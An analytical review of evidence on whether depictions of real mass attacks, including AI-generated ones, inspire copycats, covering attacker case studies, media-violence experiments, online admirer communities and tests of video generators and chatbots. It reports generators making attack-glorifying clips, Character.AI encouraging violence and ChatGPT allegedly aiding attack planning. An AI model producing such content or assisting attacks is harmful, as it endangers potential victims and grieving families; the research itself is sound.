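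Of the material in this chain, the calendar and the documentary most resemble a generated picture of an attacker as a hero, because admirers made them to celebrate attackers. Amman and colleagues show that this material circulated for years among people who wanted more attacks. They don't identify an attacker who changed his plans after watching the documentary, so its effect is unknown.

### What attackers read and watched

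If most attackers studied real records, refusing to generate new depictions would remove little of what they used. Langman (2017) gives the most detail on this question in *Different Types of Role Model Influence and Fame Seeking Among Mass Killers*, where he examined 32 attackers, mostly school shooters, using their own statements and material investigators found afterwards. He looked for the clearest cases of influence and fame-seeking, so his sample can't show how common either is.

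Much of the material was news or other factual writing. A man who attacked an elementary school in South Carolina in 1988 had reportedly read a magazine article about an earlier school attacker every day until his own attack, which came nearly four months after the article was published. He said, "I think I may have copied her." A boy who attacked his school in Reno in 2006 had read about Columbine online and had also read copies of its attackers' diaries. At least two attackers owned *Why Kids Kill*, Langman's own book about school shooters, and at least five others had written essays on school shootings for class.

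The man who attacked Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 kept a spreadsheet with details of 500 killers and edited Wikipedia articles about some of them. His computer held hundreds of documents, images and videos about Columbine, including what seems to have been a complete copy of the investigation. He would still have had almost all of this material if generative models had existed and refused to depict real attacks.

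Langman notes that several attackers also cited fiction as an influence, namely the novel *Rage* or the film *Natural Born Killers*. Game re-creations of real attacks are rarer in these cases, but according to news reports, the man who attacked Dawson College in Montreal in 2006 had said online that he liked an amateur game that re-creates Columbine, in which the player controls the attackers. He also called the Columbine attackers "modern day saints", however, so he may have sought out the game because he already admired them.

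In the documented cases, attackers studied real records of earlier attacks far more often than re-creations. This is partly because, until recently, few people could make a convincing film of a massacre. If a model refuses to depict an attack, a user who wants to study it can still turn to the kind of material that earlier attackers used, much of which is easy to find.

### The True Crime Community

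Researchers use the name "True Crime Community" for an online subculture, part of which celebrates mass killers, especially school shooters. Most people who enjoy true crime podcasts have nothing to do with it. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, called the community "one of the most significant contributors to acts of public violence" because of its links to school shootings and foiled plots.

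*Close to the Edge*, a 2026 study by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, quotes that judgement but adds that most of the community is non-violent. It uses other researchers' division of the community into four tiers. People in the first tier read about and discuss violent crimes. Those in the second have become fascinated with attackers and admire them. The third consists of violent groups that overlap with extremist ones, and the fourth is an "extremely small subset" who commit violence themselves.

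Members of the second and third tiers make and share pictures and videos of attackers, now often with AI. Graphika concludes that this normalises violence and may encourage more of it. The company observed what members posted between November 2025 and April 2026, which is good evidence of what they make and enjoy, but it did not track whether any of them later planned an attack.

The tiers could be stages that people move through, each making the next more likely, or they could just sort people by how strongly violence attracted them before they arrived. A description of the community at one moment fits both possibilities, which have very different consequences for refusal.

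Admiration for attackers is also a poor guide to intent. *How not to make a violent copycat*, published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reports that early studies of Columbine fans treated admiration for the attackers as approval of the killings. More recent research found that many fans sympathised with the attackers over the bullying they had supposedly suffered, but did not condone the killings.

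### Telling interest from influence

People drawn to violence look for material about it, and that alone could make the material seem dangerous. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million young people are already drawn to violence. Of these, 60% seek out material about attackers, compared with 2% of everyone else. Ten of the 1,000 eventually attack, and the material has no effect on whether they do.

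On average, about 20,600 people will have seen the material, including six of the ten attackers. Attacks will be about 70 times as common among people who have seen it as among people who haven't, even though the material caused none of the attacks. A researcher who studies only attackers will find massacre material on the computers of six out of ten, but will miss the more than 20,000 other people who had it and hurt nobody.

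A better study would compare attackers with people who were equally drawn to violence and saw the same material but never attacked. Mohiyeddini makes this argument about mothers who kill their children while psychotic. He adds that studying only offenders can mislead researchers even about who seeks out such material. If vulnerability and exposure both affect who offends, the two can appear linked among offenders when they are not linked in the population, or the reverse.

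Interest in violence and the influence of violent material can also reinforce each other. Mohiyeddini cites research suggesting that people rehearse violent fantasies because it relieves bad feelings, and that the relief encourages more rehearsal. Someone already interested in massacres could therefore seek out scenes of them and become more interested. Offenders with more elaborate fantasies tend to be more violent, but this may be because violent tendencies lead to more elaborate fantasies.

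#### The television episode that did not exist

The trial of Andrea Yates, who killed her five children in Texas in June 2001, shows how convincing a false story of imitation can be. The State's only mental health expert, a consultant on the television series *Law and Order*, described an episode in which a mother killed her children and was acquitted as insane. No such episode existed. Prosecutors used his account in cross-examination and in their closing argument, and the jury rejected Yates's insanity defence.

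After the appeals court reversed her conviction, a second jury found Yates not guilty by reason of insanity in 2006. She had been in and out of hospital with psychotic depression since 1999, and for months before the killings she had held delusions about Satan and her children's salvation. These delusions explain the killings without any influence from a television programme.

An expert for the defence testified that Yates had perceived personal messages from Satan in two feature films. But neither film showed anything like the killings, and Mohiyeddini finds no feature of the killings that came from either film. A person can build a film into a delusion without copying it. If the imaginary episode had been real and Yates had seen it, its resemblance to the killings would have looked like proof of imitation, although her illness would have explained them just as well.

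#### Cases that pass a stricter test

Some attackers' records do show influence that a prior interest in violence can't explain. A student who shot several people at his school in Conyers, Georgia, said afterwards that he had got the idea from Columbine and had chosen the date because it was exactly one month after that attack. Another teenager, who stabbed people at his school in Pennsylvania in 2014, had wanted to attack on the anniversary of Columbine. The school was closed that day, so he chose the birthday of one of the Columbine attackers.

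Nobody could have had these reasons for choosing a date before learning about Columbine, so the earlier attack shaped the timing of the later ones. Surette calls this a rudder effect. It is harder to say whether Columbine also triggered the later attacks. The Pennsylvania attacker wrote that "this whole event would never occur" without the Columbine attackers, which is a direct claim of causation. But he also believed that one of them was a god and that he was the god's prophet, so he was not a reliable judge of his own motives.

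The best candidates for a trigger effect are five boys aged 14 or 15, including the Conyers attacker. Each struck within two months of the attack he had mentioned. Langman found that they did little research or planning compared with other attackers he studied. One had watched the news about a 1998 school shooting in Arkansas and told classmates that somebody should do the same at their school. He carried out a shooting there 58 days after the Arkansas attack.

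Statistical studies would miss most of these cases. Only two of the five boys attacked within two weeks, and at least one of those two killed only one person, too few to count as a mass killing. The boys were also reacting to an event that had just happened and was widely discussed, so their cases are weak evidence of how a teenager would respond to a generated scene of an attack from decades earlier.

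### Technique and motive

About a quarter of the offenders in Surette's surveys had attempted a copycat crime, often as teenagers. They usually took their technique from the media. Surette believes offenders get instructions from the media more than they get motives.

The surveys cover all types of crime, not mass attacks in particular, and they depend on what offenders remember and are willing to admit. Some may blame a film to seem less responsible, and others may not know where they got an idea.

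Langman found that most of the mass killers he studied were drawn to their role models for personal reasons, such as hero worship, a feeling of similarity or something like infatuation, rather than to learn how to attack. One wrote that it was "scary how similar" a Columbine attacker had been to him, as if he were reliving that attacker's life.

Both findings could be right. A thief already has a reason to steal and may need to learn how, whereas many people could find out how to carry out an attack but almost none want to. Langman's sources probably also exaggerate the contrast, because attackers write more about their heroes than about practical matters in their journals and manifestos. The Pittsburgh attacker learned from other attackers' mistakes, so technique matters in some cases.

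If Langman is right about most mass killers, withholding practical details would leave much of the attraction to earlier attackers in place. A picture that makes an attacker look heroic or lovable offers the kind of connection his subjects described, even though it contains no instructions. His evidence doesn't show that such a picture creates the attraction in someone who doesn't already feel it.

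Fame is the other motive that earlier attacks might supply. Langman gives 15 examples of attacks by people who wanted it. In *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, Meindl, Ivy and colleagues (2025) suggest that this motive could spread when someone who badly wants attention learns from the media that a mass shooting brings it at once, takes little talent, and brings more of it when more people die. On this account, potential attackers are responding to the reward that earlier attackers received. The paper cites an average of 7.2 people killed by each fame-seeking shooter, compared with 3.0 for other mass shooters.

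This is a theory about how such people learn, and Meindl and colleagues did not test it on attackers. If it is correct, a depiction's effect depends heavily on its audience. Unlike a picture that stays on one user's computer, a video with thousands of admiring comments shows people that attackers become famous, even if the news stopped mentioning the attacker years ago.

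## Experiments with violent films, games and images

Attackers choose what they read and watch, so an interest in violence may explain both their choice of material and the attack. Experiments remove this problem by assigning the material at random. If a coin toss decides who watches a violent film and who watches a harmless one, the two groups will on average be equally drawn to violence beforehand, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from what they watched.

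Experiments cannot use attacks as their outcome, because it would be unethical to run a trial expecting some participants to kill people, and because attacks are too rare. By the formula used earlier for mass shootings, researchers would need about 24 attacks in the comparison group to detect a doubling. At a rate of five public mass shootings a year in the United States, that group would have to be nearly five times the country's population, followed for a year, and a second group of the same size would have to see the depictions. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as hostile thoughts, how loud a noise blast participants give a stranger, or agreement that violence is justified.

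### Films about suicide

Researchers in a Vienna laboratory in 2012 randomly assigned 95 adults to watch one of three Hollywood films. The main character dies by suicide in one film and overcomes a suicidal crisis but then dies of a heart attack in another, while the third film ends happily. Participants answered questions about their reasons for living before and after the film, and a higher score meant more suicidal thinking. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded anyone who scored 106 or more.

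Changes in suicidal thinking did not differ significantly between the three films (p = 0.61). Among viewers who had scored above the median beforehand, the average score rose from 97 to 104 after the suicide film and from 97 to 101 after the heart-attack film, and fell by about a point after the happy film. The published averages imply that only 11 of these viewers saw the suicide film. That film may have done some harm to vulnerable viewers, but these numbers aren't enough to separate the effect of a suicide from that of any sad ending.

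In *Suicide in Films*, Till and Niederkrotenthaler tested whether censoring a film makes it safer, which the population studies of *13 Reasons Why* could not do. Each of 154 participants, none of them suicidal, watched the original film, a censored version or a drama without a suicide. The study found no relevant differences between the groups. Viewers who identified more with the main character felt worse afterwards, but identification cannot be randomly assigned, and people who already felt low may identify more with such a character.

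Virtual reality is a more intense exposure. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* (2021) found no medium or large lasting increase in suicidal thinking after immersive suicide scenarios, but did not rule out a small one.

Longer trials are possible. Braun, Till and colleagues randomly assigned 299 teenagers to watch a video about a boy who got help or an unrelated video, and questioned them again four weeks later (*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, 2021). A similar trial could compare a heroic picture of an attacker with a neutral one and measure how much participants admire the attacker.

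### The dispute over violent games

Many more experiments have used video games. In a typical one, *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, Hollingdale and Greitemeyer (2014) assigned 101 people to play a violent or neutral game, online or offline, then measured aggression by how much chilli sauce each participant gave someone else to eat. Those who had played the violent game gave more.

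In 2010 the psychologist Craig Anderson and his colleagues pooled the experiments and found a correlation of 0.21 between playing a violent game and behaving aggressively soon afterwards. This means that the average player of a violent game was about 0.43 standard deviations more aggressive than the average player of another game. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ.)

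*The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* reanalysed the same data and concluded that bias had badly inflated the effects on feelings and behaviour. Smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, and suspiciously many results fell just inside the threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if null results stayed unpublished. Correcting for bias lowered the correlation for behaviour to between 0.02 and 0.15, depending on the method. Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They accepted that selective publishing had distorted the research, but thought the true effects were only modestly smaller than the published ones.

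One correction gave a correlation of 0.08. An experiment needs about 960 participants to detect an effect that small reliably, but four-fifths of the experiments Anderson's team rated best had fewer than 140.

Many of the early experiments also compared games that differed in more than violence, such as a shooter and a slow puzzle game. Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, avoided this by modifying one shooter to be violent or less violent, and hard or easy. They assigned 275 male students to these versions, and an actor then provoked each student and gave him a chance to retaliate. Neither violence nor difficulty had a detectable effect on retaliation. A trial of this size would detect a difference of 0.43 standard deviations about 19 times in 20, but a difference of 0.16 (a correlation of 0.08) only about one time in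 four. The result is therefore good evidence against the 2010 estimate but weak evidence against a small effect.

Participants can also guess an experiment's purpose. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some people that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and told others that the researchers wanted to show no effect. In two experiments with 788 and 1,182 people, regular players of violent games appeared less aggressive when they believed the researchers wanted to confirm the effect. Some null results may therefore come from players defending their hobby. The finding also means that people can adjust their scores on these measures at will.

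#### Studies that follow players over time

The debate has since moved to studies without random assignment, which can at least cover months or years of play. In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), Przybylski and Weinstein found no association between violent games and teenagers' aggression. They had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a method to suit the result. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed their data with a different measure of violent content and fewer statistical controls, and found an association. Some of its criticisms of the original measures may be right, but its own measures were chosen after the null result was public.

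The preregistered meta-analysis by Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships* (2020), covered 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found that the long-term effect of violent games on aggression was near zero. Ferguson has long been sceptical of media effects, but other researchers can check the analysis against its preregistered plan.

The latest dispute is over a study in which researchers questioned Czech teenagers every six months for two years. Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data and disputed the original finding of no effect. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) replied that the reanalysis used miscalculated exposure scores. For example, one participant had played games rated 2, 4 and 3 for violence, but the data listed the average as 4 instead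 of 3. Lacko and colleagues admit that their own results also vary somewhat with how they measure exposure, though none of the measures consistently shows that violent games do harm.

Their more serious complaint is about the General Aggression Model, the theory behind much of the research that finds an effect. They argue that its defenders can fit a rise, a fall or no change in aggression into the theory, so no result could count against it.

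The rival meta-analyses disagree less than this history suggests, since all of them are compatible with violent games slightly increasing aggressive behaviour in most settings. But a small average increase in ordinary aggression is very different from imitating a particular act.

### Children who find a gun

One trial came closer to testing imitation because it measured behavior that resembled what the participants had seen. Chang and Bushman (2019), in *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games*, gave pairs of children aged 8 to 12 one of three versions of *Minecraft* for 20 minutes. One child played and the other watched. Each pair then went to a room full of toys, where a cabinet held two real but disabled handguns. The main analysis covered the 220 children who found the guns.

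| Version of the game | Children | Touched a handgun | Average trigger pulls | Average pulls aimed at self or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons or monsters | 70 | 44% | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Swords | 74 | 57% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Guns | 76 | 62% | 7.6 | 3.1 |

Every column rises as Chang and Bushman predicted. But the differences in touching a gun were not statistically significant, and neither were those in total trigger pulls in their main model. Pulls aimed at a person were 18 times as common after the gun version as after the peaceful one, with an interval from 2 to 153. The interval is wide because only 39 children pulled a trigger, and a few did so many times. The children could also copy their partners, so 110 pairs provide less information than 220 separate children would.

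After adjustment for age, aggressiveness and other traits, the estimated effect was larger for swords (12 times) than for guns (7 times), though both estimates were very imprecise. If the children were copying what they had seen, the effect should have been larger for guns. An earlier trial from the same laboratory, in which 104 children watched a film clip with or without guns, also found that the gun version led children to hold a real gun longer and pull the trigger more. The two trials make it plausible that children briefly act out what they have just watched. But some of the children thought the guns were fake, and playing with an object in a toy room does not show that a child wants to hurt someone.

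### Extremist propaganda

Trials of propaganda measure whether people come to approve of political violence, which is closer to the motive for an attack. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, found only four experimental studies, with 12 samples and about 3,200 people. A single exposure increased support for radical violence by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations (interval −0.03 to 0.19). The estimate was slightly larger, at 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25), for exposure combined with an aggressive personality.

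Most of this exposure was mild. Two of the studies used altered news items, and another used clips from action films and a video about a protest. Only one showed participants real extremist propaganda, a video from the terrorist group ISIS. None of the studies had an analysis plan published in advance.

The link is much stronger in surveys, where exposure to radical content online has a correlation of 0.24 with support for radical violence. The experimental result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.04. Some of the gap must come from comparing years of radical content with one news item, but self-selection probably explains a good part of it.

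Random assignment also means that most participants watch something they would never have chosen, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how the few who would choose it react. *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information* cites a British sample in which only 6.8% had ever looked for violent extremist material.

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review that covers hateful content more generally. It pooled eight experimental results and found that exposure made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative, by 0.41 standard deviations (0.005 to 0.82). It found no increase in support for political violence.

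### Watching, playing and making

Script theory is the usual explanation of how a portrayal could lead to violence days or years later. According to the theory, a viewer stores and rehearses a script, recalls it in a similar situation, and judges whether to follow it.

According to Mohiyeddini, a portrayal can act at the start of this process by giving a person a new script or by making an existing one come to mind more easily. A generated scene can do little more than make the script easier to recall for an admirer who has already read everything about a massacre, but it could give the whole script to a teenager who has never heard of the attack.

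People might rehearse a script more thoroughly by making a depiction than by watching one. Someone who directs a scene has to decide what happens next, where everyone stands and whose view the audience shares, and may revise it many times. But a user can also type one sentence and let the model invent the rest, which takes less thought than following a film. The viewpoint probably matters too, because a director who works out how the survivors escaped is rehearsing an escape rather than an attack.

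The closest experiments compare playing a violent game with watching someone else play. Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken (2008), in *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching*, assigned 57 children aged 10 to 13 to play a violent game, watch it or play a peaceful one. They then asked classmates which children had been aggressive during free play at school. Boys who had played the violent game were more aggressive than boys who had watched it. But with three groups and two sexes, this comparison involves perhaps ten boys in each group.

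*Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2013) assigned 102 male students to play a game, watch a recording of play or watch a film, and the players showed the strongest short-term response. *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* (2026) reports that the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, also responds more strongly to playing than to watching a recording, but that could simply mean that playing is more fun.

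In the largest of these trials, Chang and Bushman expected players to be more affected than watchers, but found no difference. They suggest that 20 minutes may have been too short, and that the players hardly saw their own character. Overall, there is a little evidence that taking part strengthens the immediate effect, but none from these trials about whether it lasts.

None of these experiments had participants create a depiction, and none used AI-generated violence. Directing a scene also differs from playing a game, because the user writes the story instead of making choices within someone else's. Researchers could safely compare directing with watching by using an invented, non-graphic crime. Half the participants would direct the scene and the others would watch the result, and a month later both groups would describe how such a crime unfolds. If directing rehearses a script, the directors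 should remember more of it and recall it faster.

### From a noise blast to an attack

*Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003), a review by Anderson and other leading proponents of strong media effects, says that effects "appear larger for milder than for more severe forms of aggression". It still reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.32 between violent media and severe violence. But experiments can't measure severe violence, so those figures depend on studies in which people chose what to watch.

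The laboratory measures also leave out most of what makes an attack unlikely. A participant who blasts a stranger with noise has usually just been provoked, has the experimenter's permission and risks no punishment. The experiment is over in minutes, while someone planning an attack has weeks or months to reject the idea.

Experiments provide very little evidence about periods that long. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) criticised a paper that described a three-day experiment on violent games as long-term. The participants played again each day, so the experiment measured only immediate effects.

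In theory, a small average increase in the tendency to violence could greatly increase the number of people who commit attacks, but this depends on the assumptions used. Suppose that the tendency follows a bell curve and that only people more than five standard deviations above the average commit attacks, about one in 3.5 million. If a violent game raised everybody's tendency by 0.16 standard deviations, the number of people past that point would more than double. Even an increase of 0.04, at the bottom of the corrected range, would add 23%.

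These figures come almost entirely from the assumptions. The calculation assumes that the shift lasts, that it is as large for potential attackers as for students, and that giving someone chilli sauce and planning a massacre lie on a single scale. No experiment supports any of these assumptions, so the calculation gives no reason to expect violent games to double the number of attacks.

Null results don't rule out an effect on real attacks either, because small experiments, like small surveys, miss rare effects. If a violent game pushed one person in 10,000 towards serious violence, there would be about a 1.4% chance that the 138 or so students who played the violent version in Hilgard and colleagues' experiment included even one such person.

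## What generators produce and who makes attack depictions

The experiments on violent media used films, games and news items, so they provide little evidence about what people do with a generator. More relevant evidence comes from organisations that have sent objectionable requests to video generators and counted the refusals, and from studies of what admirers of attackers post online. This work helps estimate E in the formula for attacks prevented, the number of times susceptible people would have seen a refused depiction. Because the researchers did not track what viewers did next, it doesn't help estimate d, the number of attacks that one exposure adds.

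### Requests that generators accepted

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried the same 50 prompts on four video generators between August and October 2025. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Hedra's Character-3 refused two, and OpenAI's older Sora 1 refused none, according to the report *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*.

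Most of the prompts tested for antisemitic myths, Holocaust denial and extremist slogans or symbols, so these figures don't show how often generators refuse to depict real attacks. ADL describes eight examples in detail, and four refer to a real attack or to the people who carried it out.

| Subject of the clip | Veo 3 | Hedra | Sora 1 | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An armed man outside a mosque, referring to Christchurch | Made | Made | Made | Refused |
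| Sandy Hook and the True Crime Community | Refused | Made | Made | Refused |
| A conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks | Made | Made | Made | Refused |
| Clothing that celebrates two school attackers | Made | Made | Made | Made |

Only the mosque clip comes close to depicting an attack. The Sandy Hook clip celebrates a massacre but doesn't show any of it. It shows people outside a building with that name, holding a sign that welcomes viewers to the True Crime Community. Sora 1 can't produce sound, so its mosque clip lacked the spoken words that tied the scene to Christchurch, and most viewers would have seen an unidentified gunman.

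The clip that all four generators made is the hardest for a developer to refuse. It shows a cartoon figure in a shirt, so a filter that checks the frames for violence would not flag it. The developer would have to recognise the attackers' names. Both attacks had happened within the previous year, and any list of names would need updating after each new attack.

Sora 2's lead shows that it was stricter than the other generators, but not that it was better at distinguishing an admirer from a film director. ADL sent only objectionable prompts, so a generator that refused everything would have scored highest. The gap between Sora 1 and Sora 2 shows how much one company can change its refusals between versions, but part of the improvement may be narrow. ADL had given OpenAI some of its prompts after an earlier test, and Sora 2 refused several of those. OpenAI could have blocked those prompts without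 blocking similar ones.

### Invented school shootings

Ekō, a consumer watchdog group, tested Sora 2 with four new accounts registered to boys and girls aged 13 and 14. Futurism's *OpenAI's Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings* reports that the researchers used simple prompts to make 22 harmful videos, including some of teenagers taking drugs and children brandishing guns in school hallways.

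Despite the headline, the gun scenes that Futurism describes are invented and don't refer to any real attack. The 22 videos also don't give a success rate unless we know how many requests Ekō made. The rate would be 88% for 25 requests, but about 4% for 500. The test is good evidence that an account registered to a 13-year-old could get such a scene, but it doesn't show how Sora 2 handled a request for Columbine.

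Depictions of invented shootings are not necessarily safer than depictions of real ones. Several of the attackers Langman studied cited a novel or a feature film as an influence. But an invented scene has no real attacker for viewers to admire and adds nothing to anyone's fame. A rule against depicting real attacks would not cover it unless somebody later posted it with a caption naming a real school.

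Ekō also found that the Sora app's feeds showed gun battles and other disturbing videos even to accounts that had not generated anything. Refusal only partly addresses this problem. A company that both generates and recommends videos can, unlike a film studio, make a video for the person who asked and keep it out of everyone else's feed.

The two tests are more than a year old, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down. OpenAI's own tests of the image model it released in September 2026 have no separate category for real attacks, so they don't show whether newer generators handle these requests better.

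### What admirers of attackers make

Between November 2025 and April 2026, Graphika found that violence-glorifying communities, including parts of the True Crime Community, relied heavily on Sora to make lifelike videos of attackers. They posted most of these videos on TikTok and X. A large share re-enacted mass shootings or showed violent racist crimes. Some of the racist crimes were invented, but other videos depicted real attacks, including Columbine and a shooting spree in Isla Vista, California.

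Many videos celebrate the attacker without showing violence. In one, the Christchurch attacker performs music in front of a mosque while fireworks spell out the number of people he killed. Several others show the attackers from Sandy Hook and Robb Elementary School in Texas surrounded by smiling children. Supporters of the Islamic State and similar groups shared videos in the same style about the 2019 bombings in Sri Lanka and the 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall.

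A rule against gore would miss all of these and could still block a journalist's reconstruction. Any harm comes from the video's attitude toward the attack, which is harder for a filter to detect than blood.

Other videos leave out the attack and show attackers playing with animals, wearing cute costumes or falling in love with each other. The romantic ones regularly got thousands of views and likes. A developer could therefore refuse every depiction of a real massacre and still produce such videos, yet Langman's findings on personal attachment suggest that they might do more harm than a re-enactment of the attack.

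Some fans said online that such videos made them feel closer to the attackers and made the attackers seem "real". Graphika notes that some of these fans are minors who were small children, or not yet born, when the attacks happened. Generators can keep supplying new scenes of an old massacre to teenagers who don't remember it, whereas archives hold a fixed amount of material. This matters because copycats often draw on attacks from years earlier, but the fans' comments don't show that anyone acts on the scenes.

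Graphika also found videos that mock attackers for killing few people or for getting caught before they could begin. The mockery might encourage a deadlier attack by someone who cares what this audience thinks (a rudder effect). It might also deter some people who fear being ridiculed if they fail. But comments under these videos were often friendly to the attackers, so the mockery may have little effect.

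Some people who make such material do not admire the attacker. For example, users got Grok, the chatbot on X, to show Elon Musk as the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo. The obvious harm is to Musk's reputation and to the families of the dead, and imitation is a secondary concern.

Text generators, unlike film, can reply to the user. On Character.AI, users create chatbots with a chosen personality and talk to them. Futurism reported in March 2026 that the site still hosted versions of romanticised mass murderers, although the company had limited long chats for minors the previous October. Whether such a chatbot depicts an attack depends on the conversation, but because it replies, an admirer might well grow attached to an attacker faster than through pictures.

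#### How much of this is new

Graphika did not count the videos or estimate how many people saw them. Its researchers also searched for this material deliberately, so their examples can't show how common it is among generated videos, or even among true crime fans.

Content celebrating attackers was plentiful before generators of lifelike video spread. More than a year before Sora 2 came out, Everytown (2024), an American group that campaigns against gun violence, and the company Moonshot studied Google searches and social media. They found that content celebrating mass shootings was easy to reach and that popular sites such as YouTube hosted it. Admirers also had ordinary editing apps and simpler AI tools that could make a still picture of an attacker dance.

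To measure what generators add, researchers would need to know whether total viewing grew, or whether people who had ignored the older clips started to watch. A count of generated videos, if somebody made one, would not show this, because fans may have replaced edited clips with generated ones and watched about as much as before.

### Refusal and the move to other tools

ADL found Sora 2 the strictest of the four generators, yet Sora was the tool these communities relied on. Graphika does not separate the two versions of Sora, but it began its research a month after Sora 2's release, so much of the material probably came from the newer version.

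One likely reason is that an admirer will put up with many refusals to use the generator that makes the most lifelike videos. Persistence also matters. Suppose a generator refuses 60% of such requests, as Sora 2 did in ADL's test. If someone tries five different requests and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Real attempts are less independent, because whatever caused the first refusal often causes the next. Still, the refusal rate per request overstates the share of determined people who never get a video.

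Sora's closure goes further than refusal because it ends all of the product's output, but Graphika expects it to reduce this content only in the short term. Graphika's researchers had already seen some users turn to Veo 3 and the Chinese tools Kling AI, PixVerse AI and Hailuo AI. Substitution (s in the formula) is therefore probably high among committed admirers, and refusal by a single company would prevent only a small part of what they see.

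That is a forecast, and Graphika had no count of videos from before and after the closure to check it against. Researchers could still observe the users who moved, but less committed members may have stopped making videos, and that drop would be easy to overlook. It could matter, because a teenager with a passing interest is the person a refusal is most likely to stop.

### Attackers who used chatbots

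Public concern about AI and mass shootings has mostly focused on chatbots that help people plan them, rather than on generated depictions of attacks. The best-known document is a white paper Everytown published in late September 2026. Knighton (2026), in *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots*, criticises it from a gun-rights perspective but quotes its summary at length. The white paper surveys incidents of "chatbot-assisted gun violence" and company policies on guns and suicide.

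Everytown wants chatbots to promote gun safety, refuse to give certain information about firearms, and switch to a crisis protocol when someone who has recently discussed guns shows signs of self-harm or violent intent. It also asks companies to let users report dangerous answers, have people review risky conversations, improve referrals to the police and audit their own rules. None of this concerns pictures or stories about past attacks. A company could adopt all of it and still produce the admirer's heroic picture, because the admirer doesn't ask for information about guns or express a wish to hurt anyone.

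Some news reports made the white paper sound like a finding about the number of attacks. NewsRadio WHAM 1180's *AI Report* (2026), for example, said Everytown claims AI is exacerbating mass shootings. A collection of incidents can show that attackers used chatbots, just as they use maps and search engines, but it can't show that chatbots led to more attacks.

In December 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies for similar safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The crisis protocol they requested would have to stay on even if the user described the conversation as role play. This closes a loophole, but a rule about planning might also accidentally block some depictions, such as a novelist's scene about a character who owns a gun and wants revenge.

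Other tests of chatbots also focus on planning. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes one in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots. Most of them gave guidance on weapons, tactics or targets, and Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases. These failures are serious whether or not generators depict real attacks.

#### What the cases establish

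Everytown's white paper drew attention to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Florida's attorney general says the accused gunman asked ChatGPT about weapons and when he would find more people on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The state's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleges that ChatGPT supplied information about previous mass shootings.

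That last allegation is the most relevant to depiction, because a written account of a real shooting is a depiction in text. But facts about past shootings are in any newspaper archive, so someone refused by a model could find almost all of the same information there. Somebody who asks when a campus is busiest has also probably already begun planning. Even if every allegation is true, the case is much stronger evidence that a model helped with an attack than that it inspired one.

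In February 2026 an 18-year-old in British Columbia killed eight people, five of them schoolchildren. Authorities say she plotted the attack with ChatGPT for months. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* reports that she discussed scenarios of gun violence with it in June 2025. Those scenarios could have been stories, plans or re-creations of somebody else's attack, and the case involves depictions of real attacks only if they were re-creations. A 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had also used a chatbot for months beforehand.

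A video in Graphika's collection shows the Sandy Hook attacker rejecting a Florida teenager whom police arrested in March 2026 over an alleged plan to kill a classmate, supposedly to bring the attacker back to life. The joke depends on the alleged plot, so the plot presumably came before the video. Investigators who found such a clip on another suspect's phone could easily assume the video came first if they didn't check the order of events.

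Unlike a broadcaster, who doesn't know what a viewer made of a film, a company that runs a generator can know what someone requested, when, and in what order. These records could help in applying Mohiyeddini's stricter test of imitation, in which a person picks up a rare detail only after exposure. The test would work for details that the model added without being asked, and for other people who saw the result. It would not work for details the user requested, because the user already had them in mind, and their appearance in a later attack does not show that the picture had any influence.

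Proving an effect on motive would be even harder, because investigators would need to know how committed the person was before the first request, and the requests may be the earliest trace of any interest. ADL, Ekō and Graphika did not measure imitation. None of them compared attackers with users who made similar scenes but never planned an attack.

### How generated depictions differ from broadcast ones

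Because the direct evidence does not cover imitation, any estimate of the risk has to rely on evidence from news, drama and games. How far that evidence applies depends on how generated depictions differ from those media.

A film shows everyone the same version of an attacker, but a generator can make a version for one person. A user could ask for an attacker who looks and talks more like them, or for a scene in which the two are friends. That could strengthen the sense of similarity that some copycats describe, and raise the risk of imitation. But a private picture should appeal less to someone who mainly wants fame.

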